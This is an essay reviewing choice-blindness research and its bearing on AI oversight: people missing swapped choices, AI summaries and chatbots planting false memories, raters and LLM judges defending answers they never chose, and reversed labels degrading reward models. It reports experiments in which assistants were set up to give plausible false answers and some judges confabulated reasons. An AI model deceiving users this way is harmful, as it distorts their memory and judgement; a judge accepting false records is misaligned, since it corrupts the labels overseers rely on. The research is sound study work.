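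People who fail to notice that two jams have been swapped might only be showing that they care little about jam. In 2012, Hall and colleagues tested moral and political opinions by asking passers-by in a park to rate their agreement with a list of statements, such as that governments should be forbidden to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale. The statements were on a lightly attached slip of paper that covered a second set, some of which said the opposite. When the participant turned the page, a sticky patch on the back of the clipboard pulled the slip away. Someone who had strongly agreed with forbidding surveillance now saw their mark of strong agreement next to a statement that it should be permitted.

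The experimenter then asked people to explain some of their answers. *Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory*, a master's thesis (Cochran, 2015), reports that people noticed fewer than half of the reversals, and 69 percent accepted at least one. Just over half of all participants (53 percent) argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view. But 31 percent rejected both reversed statements, so many people do defend their opinions against a false record.

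The people in the park recognised the ratings on the survey as their own. The ratings were genuine, and only the text beside them had changed. The same thing can happen in a review system when someone edits a document after a reviewer has approved it. The approval stays on file, and the reviewer recognises it as their own.

### Whether accepted swaps change later preferences

In 2013 Hall and colleagues reported that false feedback on a political survey shifted people's attitudes and voting intentions, and in 2018 Thomas Strandberg and colleagues reported lasting changes in political attitudes. Some people may still return to their original opinion after defending a reversed one. Participants in the 2018 study noticed more of the false answers on issues they felt strongly about. The researchers counted an alteration as noticed only if the participant corrected it, so someone who noticed a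 false answer, thought it over and let it stand would have counted as blind to it.

Johansson and others tested later preferences by showing people the same pairs of faces twice. People chose the same face again in 93 percent of ordinary pairs but in only 57 percent of swapped pairs. When they had not noticed the swap, they switched to the other face 56 percent of the time. This figure probably overstates the effect, because people are more likely to miss a swap when they had no strong preference, and they would waver on those pairs anyway. The comparison between 93 and 57 percent does not have this problem.

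The apparent change in preference may have another explanation. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) point out that participants in these experiments rated the faces immediately after explaining their choice, and always rated the supposedly chosen face first. Participants who simply rated the first face higher would have seemed to change their preference, and that early rating could have influenced their later choices.

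Taya and colleagues therefore moved the ratings to a separate task. In Singapore, 32 people chose one face from each of 20 pairs on a screen. They gave no explanation for ten pairs, explained their real choice for five, and for the other five were asked to explain why they had chosen the face they had in fact rejected. About six minutes later they rated every face on its own, in random order, and 25 of them rated the faces again online after about two weeks. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much higher they rated the faces they had originally chosen than the ones they had rejected.

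| Type of pair | Minutes later | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Choice only | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained the real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Explained the swapped face | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Minutes later, the swap had cut people's preference for the face they originally chose by almost half, though they still preferred it on average. Explaining a real choice had strengthened the preference by nearly as much as the swap weakened it. After two weeks, preferences no longer differed among the three kinds of pair, but a sample of 25 could easily miss a small lasting effect.

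Harald Merckelbach and colleagues found a longer-lasting change in 2011 when they altered people's reports of their own psychological symptoms. Participants rated 90 symptoms from 0 to 4, and the researchers moved two of the ratings by two points before asking for an explanation. A week later, the 63 percent who had accepted both changes rated those symptoms higher than the other participants did, although they had reported no more symptoms at the start. The Singapore result may differ because people can look at a face again when they re-rate it, while people rating how often they had unpleasant thoughts have to rely on memory, and perhaps on what they last said about it.

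### Altered witness statements

Witnesses also have to rely on memory, and they often reread their statements before testifying. In 2016 Kevin Cochran, Elizabeth Loftus and others published two experiments on what happens if somebody has changed the statement. The first appears to be the one that Cochran's thesis describes in detail.

The study began with 186 students, who watched a three-minute slideshow online in which a woman meets three people, one of whom steals her wallet. After 15 minutes of personality questionnaires, they answered ten questions about details such as the thief's height and the colour of his jacket, each on a 15-point scale. After more questionnaires, they saw their answers again, but the program had moved three of the ten by four points. A student who had put the thief's height at five feet ten might read six feet, or five feet eight. The program told half the students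 that these were their own earlier answers, and the other half that they came from another participant. To make sure that everyone took in the altered answers, it asked a follow-up question about each, such as the brand of the jacket. After a last round of questionnaires, the students answered the original ten questions again.

Cochran analysed the 165 students who passed simple attention checks. On average, their answers moved about one point, a quarter of the way, towards the altered version. They left 39 percent of the altered answers exactly as first given, compared with 59 percent of the unaltered ones. When they changed an altered answer, they moved it towards the altered version 81.5 percent of the time. So about half of the altered answers moved towards the altered version, whereas about a fifth of the unaltered answers moved in any one direction.

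Some of that gap may arise because students also reread their unaltered answers, which reminded them of what they had said and probably kept those answers stable. The program chose the direction of each change at random, so some false answers were closer to the truth than the student's own. The experiment shows that a false record moves later testimony towards it, but does not measure how much less accurate the testimony becomes.

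Only seven students mentioned anything close to the real purpose when asked if something had seemed odd. Cochran's most generous count, 36 percent, includes everyone who reported any oddity or picked the true purpose from four options. On one of two measures, the alterations had a somewhat stronger effect when students believed the answers were another person's. On the other, the supposed source made no difference. To explain the stronger effect, Cochran suggests that people who took the answers for their own could notice the errors and resist them.

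In the second experiment, people watched a man steal a stereo from a car and picked him out of six photographs. The experimenters later showed some of them one of the other five photographs as if it were the one they had picked, and asked how they had chosen it. More than half did not notice the swap. When everyone saw the six photographs again, 35 percent of the people who had been shown a swapped photograph changed their identification, significantly more than in the control group, and most of those who changed picked the face in the swapped photograph. Cochran and colleagues report that 54 percent of those who had missed the swap changed their identification, compared with 13 percent of those who had noticed it. Noticing may have protected people, but those who noticed probably also remembered the thief better to begin with, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

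Cochran's group called the effect memory blindness. It connects misinformation research with choice blindness research, because the altered statement is both post-event information about the crime and a false record of what the witness said. *Self-delivered misinformation*, a later study, found the same effect face to face, with no delay or distracting task between the first answers and the altered ones. Most participants justified something they had never reported, and most of those who missed the change gave inconsistent answers afterwards.

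None of these experiments shows that the original memory is gone. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, tested this by asking 88 people to rate how sympathetic they found 20 women's faces, on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers then changed three of each person's ratings by three points, showed people the ratings again and asked for their reasons. People noticed 107 of the 264 changes, or 40.5 percent (the abstract mistakenly gives this as the share they missed). The researchers then told everyone that some ratings had been altered and asked them to recall the originals.

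People recalled their original rating exactly for 46.2 percent of the altered faces and 45.8 percent of the others, and they gave the false rating less than 3 percent of the time. They recalled the original more often when they had noticed the change than when they had missed it (52.3 against 42.7 percent), but the difference was not statistically significant. A finer measure showed a small shift towards the false ratings. Some participants may have rated the faces afresh instead of recalling their earlier ratings. Even so, their opinions had stayed much the same, and they could have used them to recognise that the displayed rating was wrong.

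By contrast, nobody told Cochran's students before the final test that the record might be false, so some may have trusted it over a vague memory, as McCloskey and Zaragoza argued about misled witnesses. Johansson, Hall and Sikström also found in an earlier study that people often remembered the swapped picture as their own choice. A false record can therefore change what people say about the past while they can still correct it.

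### How much detection varies

People notice swaps at different rates in different studies. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues, 2014), 87 German pupils aged 11 to 16 chose between pairs of objects such as classroom chairs, and the program swapped the chairs. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018), 60 Chinese students chose between neutral faces and also between sad faces. The table compares the results of these two studies with those of the studies already described.

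| Study and material | Noticed at once | After later questions |
|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues, faces on cards | 13% | at most 26% |
| Taya and colleagues, faces on a screen | 17% | 75% of people |
| Sauerland and colleagues, chairs on a screen | 10% | 55–58% |
| Wang, Zhao and colleagues, neutral faces | 28% | 34% |
| Wang, Zhao and colleagues, sad faces | 16% | 18% |
| Sagana and colleagues, ratings of faces | 40.5% | not reported |

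Detection rates vary between studies partly because of how detection is scored. Taya and colleagues gave each person five swaps, and 37.5 percent of people noticed at least one immediately, more than double the percentage of swaps noticed. Another 37.5 percent mentioned the wrong faces when then asked a general question about problems with the task. The researchers then falsely told participants that only one of two groups had seen swaps, and 81 percent placed themselves in that group, though some were probably guessing. The pupils in the German study answered a similar question, so the figure for their later detection may also include guesses.

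How often people notice a swap also depends on the material. People noticed only half as many swaps between sad faces as between neutral ones, although the faces within each pair were about equally similar in both sets. Happy faces made no difference to detection. In the Singapore study, people who had noticed one swap were more likely to notice the next, but seven of the 12 people who had immediately noticed a swap failed to report a later one.

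Whether people notice a change may depend more on how well they knew the subject before the experiment than on how much the choice matters to them. Children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85 percent of swaps. Another group of researchers altered adults' answers about their own misconduct, changing "never" to "sometimes" for acts such as shoplifting. The adults noticed 85 percent of the changes, or 64 percent if a week had passed. Some of the German pupils believed that their headmaster would use their preferences to buy furniture for the school, but they had only just seen the chairs, and they noticed swaps no more often than the other pupils did.

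People also miss swaps when the choice is an identification. In a field experiment, researchers had two strangers talk to passers-by in a city centre and then asked the passers-by to pick each stranger out of six photographs. The researchers swapped one of the choices, and *This is the person you selected* (2014) reports that 39.8 percent of people still showed no awareness of the swap in a final questionnaire.

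### Noticing without saying so

All these figures depend on participants reporting the swaps they notice. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) argues that many people who seem blind to a swap have noticed it but kept quiet, which the paper calls covert detection. In the first experiment, 41 people looked at 30 pairs of colour photographs and guessed which photograph in each pair had scored higher in a competition. The program swapped eight of the choices. The wrong picture stayed on the screen for five seconds before the participant had to explain the choice, while an eye tracker measured the person's pupils, which widen with surprise. At the end, participants learned about the swaps and were given a sheet showing all 30 pairs, on which they marked the ones they thought were affected.

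Participants had objected to 185 of the 328 swaps (56 percent) at the time, but marked 277 (84 percent) on the sheet. On average, they wrongly marked fewer than one of the other 22 pairs. Ten people had never objected but marked an average of nearly seven of the eight swaps. Nine of these ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Most participants who had objected to only some swaps said they had first suspected a wrong key press or a computer error.

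Eight of the ten participants who had stayed silent about the swap admitted giving reasons for pictures they knew they had not chosen. One had been visibly surprised by the first two wrong pictures and then explained why they were the better ones. Such reasons are not confabulations, because they are insincere. A researcher who had only the recordings of the explanations would have found it hard to tell that they were insincere.

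The second experiment used grey photographs of women's faces, as in 2005, and found weaker evidence of silent noticing. The 23 participants objected to 60 percent of the swaps. Of the 68 swaps that drew no objection, they later marked 20, or 29 percent, compared with 83 percent in the first experiment. Grassi and colleagues combine the two experiments and estimate that people had noticed 65.5 percent of the swaps they did not report.

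An average of two such different results says little about either. The sheet is also a poor test of memory for faces, since people marked only 53 percent of the swaps that they themselves had objected to. One can make a rough correction by assuming that silent noticers would mark a swap as often as people who had objected (53 percent), and that people who noticed nothing would mark it as often as they marked unaffected pairs (9 percent). If s is the share of unreported swaps that people had noticed, then

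0.53s + 0.09(1 − s) = 0.29

which gives s = 0.45. The same calculation for the colour photographs gives 96 percent. Both figures could be too high, because a person can also work out a swap in hindsight. Someone who remembers explaining one picture, and on seeing the pair again clearly prefers the other, can infer that the program switched them. This works only for swapped pairs, so the low number of wrong marks does not rule it out.

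The pupil measurements avoid the problem of hindsight but have one of their own. Pupils widened more for swapped pictures than for real choices, whether or not the person objected. In the experiment with faces they did so even for swaps that the person neither objected to nor marked later. Philip Pärnamets and colleagues had found a similar widening for unreported swaps in 2023 and took it as a sign of mental effort without awareness. A wider pupil shows that something in the person responded to the mismatch, but it can't show that the person knew about it. (Measurements inside language models with altered output raise a similar question.)

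Grassi and colleagues call their evidence conclusive, and it is strong for the colour photographs, but they acknowledge that it may not fully apply to card tricks. Someone holding a photograph that they saw the experimenter slide across the table can't blame the swap on a faulty program, and may doubt their own memory or hesitate to accuse the experimenter. In the 2005 experiment, many participants seemed surprised, and some disbelieving, when they learned of the swaps, which is hard to explain if they had already known. Sauerland and colleagues also found no link between the pupils' need for approval and how often they noticed. Participants in the 2005 experiment said nothing at the time about 87 percent of the swaps. They had probably noticed some of these, but nobody knows how many.

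### Where detection fails

A reviewer who accepts a false record of their own decision may never have encoded that decision in memory, may not have noticed the mismatch, or may have noticed it and not reported it. These three causes need different remedies, but they look the same in a log of reviews.

Encoding fails when a person chooses without storing what they chose or why. This is more likely when they have little time or no real preference, which fits the finding that people objected to more swaps when they had been confident in their choice. A reviewer who has no memory of the choice can't check the record against it, so encouraging them to speak up will not help. Giving them more time might help, as might having them write down a reason when they decide. If they had no preference between two answers from a model, a swap does little harm to the training data because their choice was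 already random. It does real harm if one answer was clearly better and the reviewer was too rushed to take in which one.

Other reviewers remember their original preference well enough but never compare it with what they are shown. Participants in the sympathy study recalled their original ratings about as often for altered faces as for unaltered ones, yet they didn't comment on most of the alterations. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if asked to look for them. An organisation can prompt the comparison by asking reviewers to restate their preference before they see the record, or by showing them both options again. A general warning may do less, since *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* found that it led people to detect swaps sooner but not more often. Reviewers who compare can also raise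 false alarms. In Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), *The right face at the wrong place*, people confidently rejected the outcome they had wanted when they reached it through a wrong movement.

If reviewers notice a wrong record and say nothing, better memory and closer attention will not help. Grassi and colleagues suggest that people object when accepting the wrong outcome would be worse for them than showing distrust and correcting it. This is a reason to ask reviewers directly whether each record is right, and to make "no" as easy to answer as "yes". Reviewers who assume they pressed the wrong key also have no reason to report a fault in the system. Participants in both of the 2025 experiments objected more as the swaps added up. Only ten of the 41 people who judged colour photographs objected to the first swap, though 31 marked it later. In ordinary review work, wrong records may be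 too rare for anyone to see a second.

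## Experiments with people who read or rate AI output

People who check language models work mostly with text, so experiments with faces and jam are only a rough guide to how well they check. Two studies from 2026 are closer to this work. In one, people who had watched an accident read a chatbot's summary of it, instead of filling in a questionnaire as the 1978 participants had. In the other, a website swapped the answers that paid raters had just chosen.

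### Summaries of an event people had seen

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) showed people a 25-second animated clip in which a red car approaches a junction, turns right and hits a pedestrian. Some saw a stop sign at the junction and others a yield sign. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary that named either the sign they had seen or the other one. They then answered 12 two-option questions about the clip. Of the people who had read an accurate summary, 83.6 percent picked the correct sign, compared with 44.8 percent of those who had read a misleading one.

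Press reports give different sample sizes. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) gives 331, the number of people who completed both sessions. Khusainov's Russian news report, *Faulty AI Summaries Can Distort Memories of Events* (2026), reports that 360 people started and that the researchers excluded three of those 331 for failing an attention check, which left 328 for the main analysis.

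The misled readers still remembered most of the clip. Participants answered an average of 91.4 percent of the other 11 questions correctly, and 96.6 percent knew that the accident happened in daylight, which the summary did not mention. On the question about the sign, the misled group scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so many of them must have taken their answer from the summary.

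This does not show that the summary changed anyone's memory. McCloskey and Zaragoza's argument about the 1978 scores applies here too. If 28 percent of readers remembered the sign, 54 percent of the rest accepted whichever sign the summary named, and the others guessed, readers of the misleading summary would score 44.8 percent and readers of the accurate one 83.6 percent, without any change in memory. Both summaries named a sign, so the experiment also had no comparison group that read nothing about it. The gap between the groups probably reflects both help from the accurate summary and harm from the misleading one.

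Sim and colleagues also tested whether knowing that AI wrote the text helps. They told some readers that the summary came from an AI system and others that a professional transcriber had written it, although all the versions started from the same ChatGPT summary. Among misled readers, 46.3 percent of those who believed AI wrote the summary picked the right sign, compared with 43.4 percent of those who believed a person did. The difference was not significant, and the researchers found no significant link with people's trust in AI or how often they used chatbots.

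With roughly 80 people in each of these groups, the label's effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 18. The result therefore rules out strong protection from the label, but not a modest benefit. The label also gave readers little reason to be suspicious. The discredited source in Dodd and Bradshaw's experiment had a stake in the case, and readers may not think a chatbot has one.

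The researchers introduced the wrong sign by editing the chatbot's summary. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes how they cut the sentences about details that differed between the two clips and inserted text from other AI summaries. To find out what errors models make without such editing, the team asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to summarise each clip five times, and told them to be factual and not to speculate.

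All 20 summaries contained errors, between seven and 21 each. Thirteen described a central event wrongly, and 12 added things the clips did not show, such as extra pedestrians and vehicles. On average, the summaries left out 51.6 percent of the 19 details the researchers had listed as central. Nineteen of the 20 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian, and one stated that the pedestrian had shifted position without entering the road.

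The researchers acknowledge that two clips, two models and one prompt are too few to give a general error rate. Another limitation is that the memory experiment tested a substitution, while the most striking error in the real summaries was an omission. A person who has seen a car knock somebody down is unlikely to forget it because a summary leaves it out, and may well notice the omission. The omission is more dangerous for a reader who never saw the clip and would not learn that there had been a collision.

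Summaries can also improve what people remember. In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) found that people who read AI summaries of historical events scored higher on knowledge tests than people who read expert blog posts or Wikipedia articles. The benefit was the same whether or not readers knew that AI had written the text, and even when the summaries were politically slanted. These readers were learning about the events, so the summaries did not compete with the readers' own memories. But if a summary makes true details easier to remember, it may well make false details easier to remember too.

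Researchers have started trying the procedure on documents with legal consequences. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) used an AI-generated report of a police incident in a study of 432 people, *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*.

### Chatbots and edited pictures

The first experiment of this kind used an interviewer instead of a summary. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan et al., 2024) built on Loftus and Palmer's work with leading questions. According to Toronto Caribbean, 200 people watched a short security-camera video of a robbery and then joined one of four groups. A control group went straight to a memory test. Another group first answered 25 yes/no questions on a form, five of them misleading. A third got its questions from a scripted chatbot, and the last talked to a chatbot that generated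 its own replies.

The generative chatbot significantly increased false memories. This may be because it could respond to what a witness had just said, and so return to a false detail or build on it, which a form cannot do. However, the experiment did not isolate this feature. Chan and colleagues also found that people were more susceptible if they knew less about chatbots, knew more about AI technology in general, or were more interested in criminal investigations. With only about 50 people in each group, such patterns can easily appear by chance, and Sim's team found no link with how often people used chatbots.

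A 2025 experiment from the same circle of researchers compared the effects of chatbot conversations and AI summaries on memory. People read articles about a shoplifting case in the UK, the funding of drug development and Thai politics after the 2023 election. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* explains that some then read an AI summary of the article and others discussed it with a chatbot. In each case the AI either kept to the facts or mixed in some false points. *Slip through the chat*, an online account of the study, reports that it had 180 participants and that talking to the misleading chatbot made false memories 2.92 times as likely as reading only the original articles. The misleading summaries had a much weaker effect.

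The test in this study is close to what a reviewer does. It listed 15 points, ten from the article and five false ones, and people had to say whether each had appeared in the article, with "unsure" as a third option. Someone who remembered a point as coming from the chatbot should have answered "no". But unlike Lindsay and Johnson's source test, this one did not offer the later source as an answer. If it had, some of the people misled by the chatbot might have identified it as the source.

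Pictures have a similar effect. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2025), 200 people looked at a set of images, did an unrelated task, and then saw either the original images again, AI-edited versions, AI-generated videos of the originals, or AI-generated videos of the edited versions. Videos of edited images had the strongest effect. People who saw them had 2.05 times as many false recollections as the control group and were 1.19 times as confident in their false memories.

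Pat Pataranutaporn, who worked on this research, suggests in MIT Media Lab's *AI doesn't just lie* that implanting a memory takes less effort than producing a convincing fake. Someone who can persuade people that they once read something on a newspaper's website doesn't have to build a copy of the site, because "people don't usually question their own memory". However, the researchers in these experiments set up the AI to mislead. The results measure what such a system can do, but not how often an ordinary chatbot would mislead people by accident.

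### Readers who can go back to the original

Sim's participants had to answer from memory, a day or two after watching a 25-second clip. Many reviewers don't have to rely on memory, since an editor can open the source document and an engineer can run the code. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, tested what people do when the original is one click away.

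In their experiment, 917 people answered three rounds of three questions about YouTube videos on the 2025 Louvre robbery, the history of the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. The videos lasted either less than a minute or between one and five minutes. A control group had only the videos, while the others could also ask an AI assistant with access to the same videos. For some of them, the assistant gave good answers in the first two rounds and then, without warning, plausible false ones in the third. The researchers recorded whether each person had watched more than half of the passage that contained the answer. The table shows how accuracy compared with the control group's.

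| Assistant | Watched the passage | Did not watch it |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 3 to 7 points higher | 27 to 35 points higher |
| Deceptive | 5 to 9 points lower | 29 to 32 points lower |

People who had not seen the passage got only about 20 percent of the answers right when the assistant was deceptive. Average confidence was about 4.5 out of 5 in every condition, so a supervisor could not have used it to identify the answers that needed checking.

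Watching the passage seems to have protected people from most of the harm, but the researchers assigned the assistant at random and let participants choose whether to watch. Those who watched may already have been more careful, or more suspicious of the assistant. An organisation that made everyone look at the original would therefore probably see a smaller benefit than the one in these figures.

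The other difficulty is that many people don't check the original. In the deceptive round, participants answered 45 percent of the questions about short videos without having watched the relevant passage, and 60 percent of those about longer ones. They had some reason to skip it, since the assistant had worked well for two rounds and saved them time, about 25 percent on the longer videos. Reviewers whose model is usually right are in the same position. Access to the original helps them only if they use it, and each correct answer makes checking seem less necessary.

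Which text a reviewer reads first may also matter. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to rate four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash, on a five-point scale. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or a few of the reviews, and a third time after reading the other. The researchers rewrote real Amazon summaries into positive and negative versions that covered the same features, so that they could pair a positive summary with negative reviews, or the reverse.

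A summary shifted people's attitudes by about 0.9 points if they saw it before the reviews, and by about 0.4 if they saw it afterwards. The reviews had a similar influence whether people read them first or second. When the summary and reviews disagreed, people moved further towards the reviews, contrary to the researchers' prediction. So the reviews could displace an impression left by the summary, at least when people read them straight away.

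Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even when the summary had changed their opinion more. Wang, Goyal and colleagues take this as a sign that people underestimate how much a summary influences them. The evidence is indirect, because a person can find a text unhelpful and still know that it swayed them. But it suggests that an organisation should not rely on its reviewers to say how much a model's summary has shaped their judgement.

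Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes an experiment in which people said they would buy a product in 83.7 percent of cases after reading a positive AI summary of its reviews, compared with 52.3 percent after reading the original reviews. The effect does not involve memory. The summaries had changed the tone of the reviews, and people who saw only a summary could not correct it because they had nothing to compare it with.

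### Raters who are shown the wrong answer

The paid raters who supply preference labels normally have both answers on the screen when they choose, so they don't need to remember anything. Wu tested what happens immediately after the choice. He recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked each of them to compare 20 pairs of short chatbot answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences that Anthropic released for training models.

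After ten of the 20 choices, participants were asked to give a written reason. In less than a second, the website replaced the two answers with a page that showed only one, under a heading that identified it as the response the participant had selected. On four of those ten pages, it was the response they had rejected. The page did not show the other answer or the A and B labels, so participants could detect the swap only by remembering what they had chosen.

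The raters objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 percent, a little below the 13 percent that Johansson and colleagues found with faces. Thirty-nine of the 50 raters objected to none. Their reasons for the swapped answers were about as long as their reasons for real choices and took about as long to write.

Raters counted as detecting a swap only if they wrote that the answer on the page was not the one they had selected. Someone who wrote only that the answer was poor counted as having missed the swap, though that would be an odd thing to say about one's own choice. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine people who had never objected described what the website had done. Together with the 11 who had objected at least once, they make up 40 percent of the sample. As in the experiments with faces, these nine may have noticed at the time and said nothing, or they may have realized only in hindsight.

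Wu sorted the reasons that participants gave after undetected swaps into three kinds, using several language models as raters and then checking their decisions by hand. "Accepted" reasons draw on the answer that the website displayed, "recall" reasons fit the answer that the person originally chose, and "generic" reasons, such as a remark that the answer is clearer, could apply to either. In one "accepted" case, a participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star that connected the name with the planet Venus. The website then displayed the rejected answer, in which Lucifer is itself a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate, and repeated the claim about brightness.

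Only the accepted reasons are clear cases of confabulation, and only if the person was sincere. Wu sees the recall reasons as a sign of implicit detection, meaning that some part of the person registered the original choice even though they didn't report a swap. A simpler possibility is that a rater in a hurry already had a reason in mind when choosing and typed it without reading the page. That rater would have detected nothing, even implicitly, and the reason would accurately explain their original choice.

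The 91 percent miss rate measures how often raters failed to notice a swap, not how often labels were wrong. Wu's raters made their choice before the swap, and a normal system would have stored that choice correctly. A label would be wrong only if the software recorded the wrong answer and the rater, as the only check, missed the error. If the software misrecorded one choice in 100 and raters caught 9 percent of these errors, 0.91 percent of labels would be wrong. That is a small share, though barely below the 1 percent that would be wrong with no check. For 16 percent of labels to be wrong, the software would have to misrecord nearly 18 percent of choices.

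The result is more relevant to quality control. A company might ask raters to explain their choices and take a sensible explanation as confirmation that the recorded choice is correct. In Wu's experiment, that check would have passed nine out of ten wrong records. Using an LLM judge instead would not necessarily help, since Wu found that some LLM judges also defend choices they did not make.

### How far raters agree

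Many of Wu's raters may have had no strong preference to remember. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The dataset's own researchers had agreed with its raters 63 percent of the time.

These figures are easier to interpret with a simple model. Suppose one answer in each pair really is better, and two people each identify it with probability q, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

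q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 63 percent gives q = 0.75, and 56.1 percent gives q = 0.67. On these assumptions, between a quarter and a third of labels are for the worse answer even when nobody has swapped anything.

The assumptions favor the idea that there is a correct label. People may disagree because they want different things from a chatbot, and then neither is mistaken. Disagreement between two people also does not show that either person's preferences are unstable. To measure that, researchers would have to give the same person the same pair again after a delay and see whether the choice changed. The experiments with faces suggest that the choice often would change after an undetected swap, but Wu did not ask his raters to choose again.

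Low agreement makes the 91 percent less surprising, since many of these choices were probably close to guesses. Raters who compare a correct answer with a dangerous one might do much better.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu then examined, without using raters, how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate. He took the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF and reversed the labels on a random 10, 20, 30 or 50 percent of them. He then trained two types of reward model, one with 86 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and one with two billion, and tested them all on 8,552 other pairs with unaltered labels.

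He measured accuracy and reward margin. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer people had preferred. The reward margin is the average amount by which the preferred answer's score exceeds the other's. The smaller model's margin halved when about 16 percent of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's when about 33 percent were. Accuracy hardly changed at first, falling by 0.9 of a percentage point when 10 percent of the labels were reversed, a drop that no routine check would pick up.

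The Bradley–Terry formula explains most of this. If raters prefer answer A with probability p, and someone reverses a random share s of the labels, the share of records that favour A becomes

p′ = s + (1 − 2s)p

Training then fits the difference between the two scores to p′ instead of p, which makes the difference ln(p′ / (1 − p′)). The table shows how this affects an answer that would lead by two points if all the labels were right.

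| Labels reversed | Records that favour the better answer | Lead in score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 2.00 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.42 |
| 20% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 30% | 65% | 0.63 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

The better answer's lead halves when about 20 percent of the labels are wrong, which is within the range that Wu measured. But that answer stays ahead until half the labels are wrong, and accuracy depends only on which answer is ahead. A smaller margin with almost unchanged accuracy is therefore roughly what we should expect from random errors.

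A halved margin is not a serious problem in itself, because a reward model that halved every score would still rank the answers in the same order. The harm comes from changes in the order, which Wu also found. With 10 percent of labels reversed, the smaller model ranked 11.3 percent of the test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because most of these changes cancelled out. About 6.1 percent of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2 percent from wrong to right. Any retraining changes some close decisions, so the reversed labels may not have caused all of these differences.

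As the labels got worse, the scores depended more on superficial features. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30 percent of them reversed. If developers used such a model in training, they would reward long answers somewhat more and good ones somewhat less.

Wu also reversed 30 percent of the labels selectively. When he reversed the pairs with the smallest margins, the signal almost disappeared, and the smaller model changed its ranking on 40 percent of the test pairs, compared with only 23 percent when he reversed the pairs with the largest margins. The result is odd, because a reversed label on a near tie should mislead a model less than one on a clear case, and it needs to be replicated. If it holds up, it is a problem for systems that depend on raters to catch errors, because people are most likely to miss a swap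 when the choice is close.

Developers often use a reward model to pick the best of several candidate answers. To test how wrong labels affect this, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model pick the one it scored highest. The more labels he had reversed, the less the picks improved on random choice, and with half the labels reversed they were no better than random. Yet for every model, the score of the chosen answer rose as the number of candidates grew. This happens even when the scores are meaningless, because the highest of 64 random numbers is usually higher than the highest of eight, so a developer who watched only the model's scores would think the answers were steadily improving.

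These experiments show what effect wrong labels would have, but not how many there are. Wu introduced the errors himself, in most cases at random, whereas mistakes by tired raters or faulty software tend to follow a pattern. His zero percent baseline already included whatever disagreement existed in HH-RLHF. The 16 percent threshold counts only the errors he added, so it can't be compared directly with the rate at which raters disagree. Wu also scored the selected answers with the reward model trained on the original labels. This measures how far the other models had drifted from that one, but not whether people would like the answers less.

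Wu could still detect the errors, even in the 10 percent condition, by training several models and comparing their scores statistically. If he had a model known to be clean, he could detect the 20 percent condition with a single comparison. Developers rarely have such a model, because training one requires labels they already trust.

Large-scale errors have already gone unnoticed outside the laboratory. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of rated answers for training models. Somebody found the bug months after the release by inspecting the data by hand. Correcting it changed which answer the ratings favoured in nearly half of the examples. The errors did not require any rater to overlook anything, and because they came from a bug rather than chance, Wu's curves cannot show how much harm they did.

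## Experiments that give models a false record of their own past

A user can misstate what a model said earlier while the transcript still shows the model's actual words, or a developer can alter the transcript itself. Most models catch the misstatement. Far fewer recognise that they didn't write the altered text, because the rest of the conversation may not contradict it.

### Judges told that they chose the other answer

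After his experiment with paid raters, Wu gave a similar task to fifteen LLM judges from eight companies, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and several Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. Each judge compared 200 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, chose one from each pair and gave its reasons. If it had chosen B, the user's next message began "Great, so you preferred Response A" and asked what made A stronger. In a control condition, the user sent the same message with the correct letter, which separates the effect of the false attribution from the effect of asking again.

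Nine of the fifteen judges accepted at most 1.5 percent of the false attributions. The other six accepted between 4.1 and 33 percent. Wu's human raters let 91 percent pass, but they had to rely on memory, whereas each judge could still read its own verdict and reasons in the context window.

When a judge accepted a false attribution, its response could closely resemble choice blindness. DeepSeek-V3 corrected 99 of 100 false attributions in a pilot, but Wu reproduces an exchange in which it accepted one. It had picked B and called A "unhelpful and repetitive". When told that it had preferred A, it praised A for addressing the user's request directly and criticized B for going off on a tangent.

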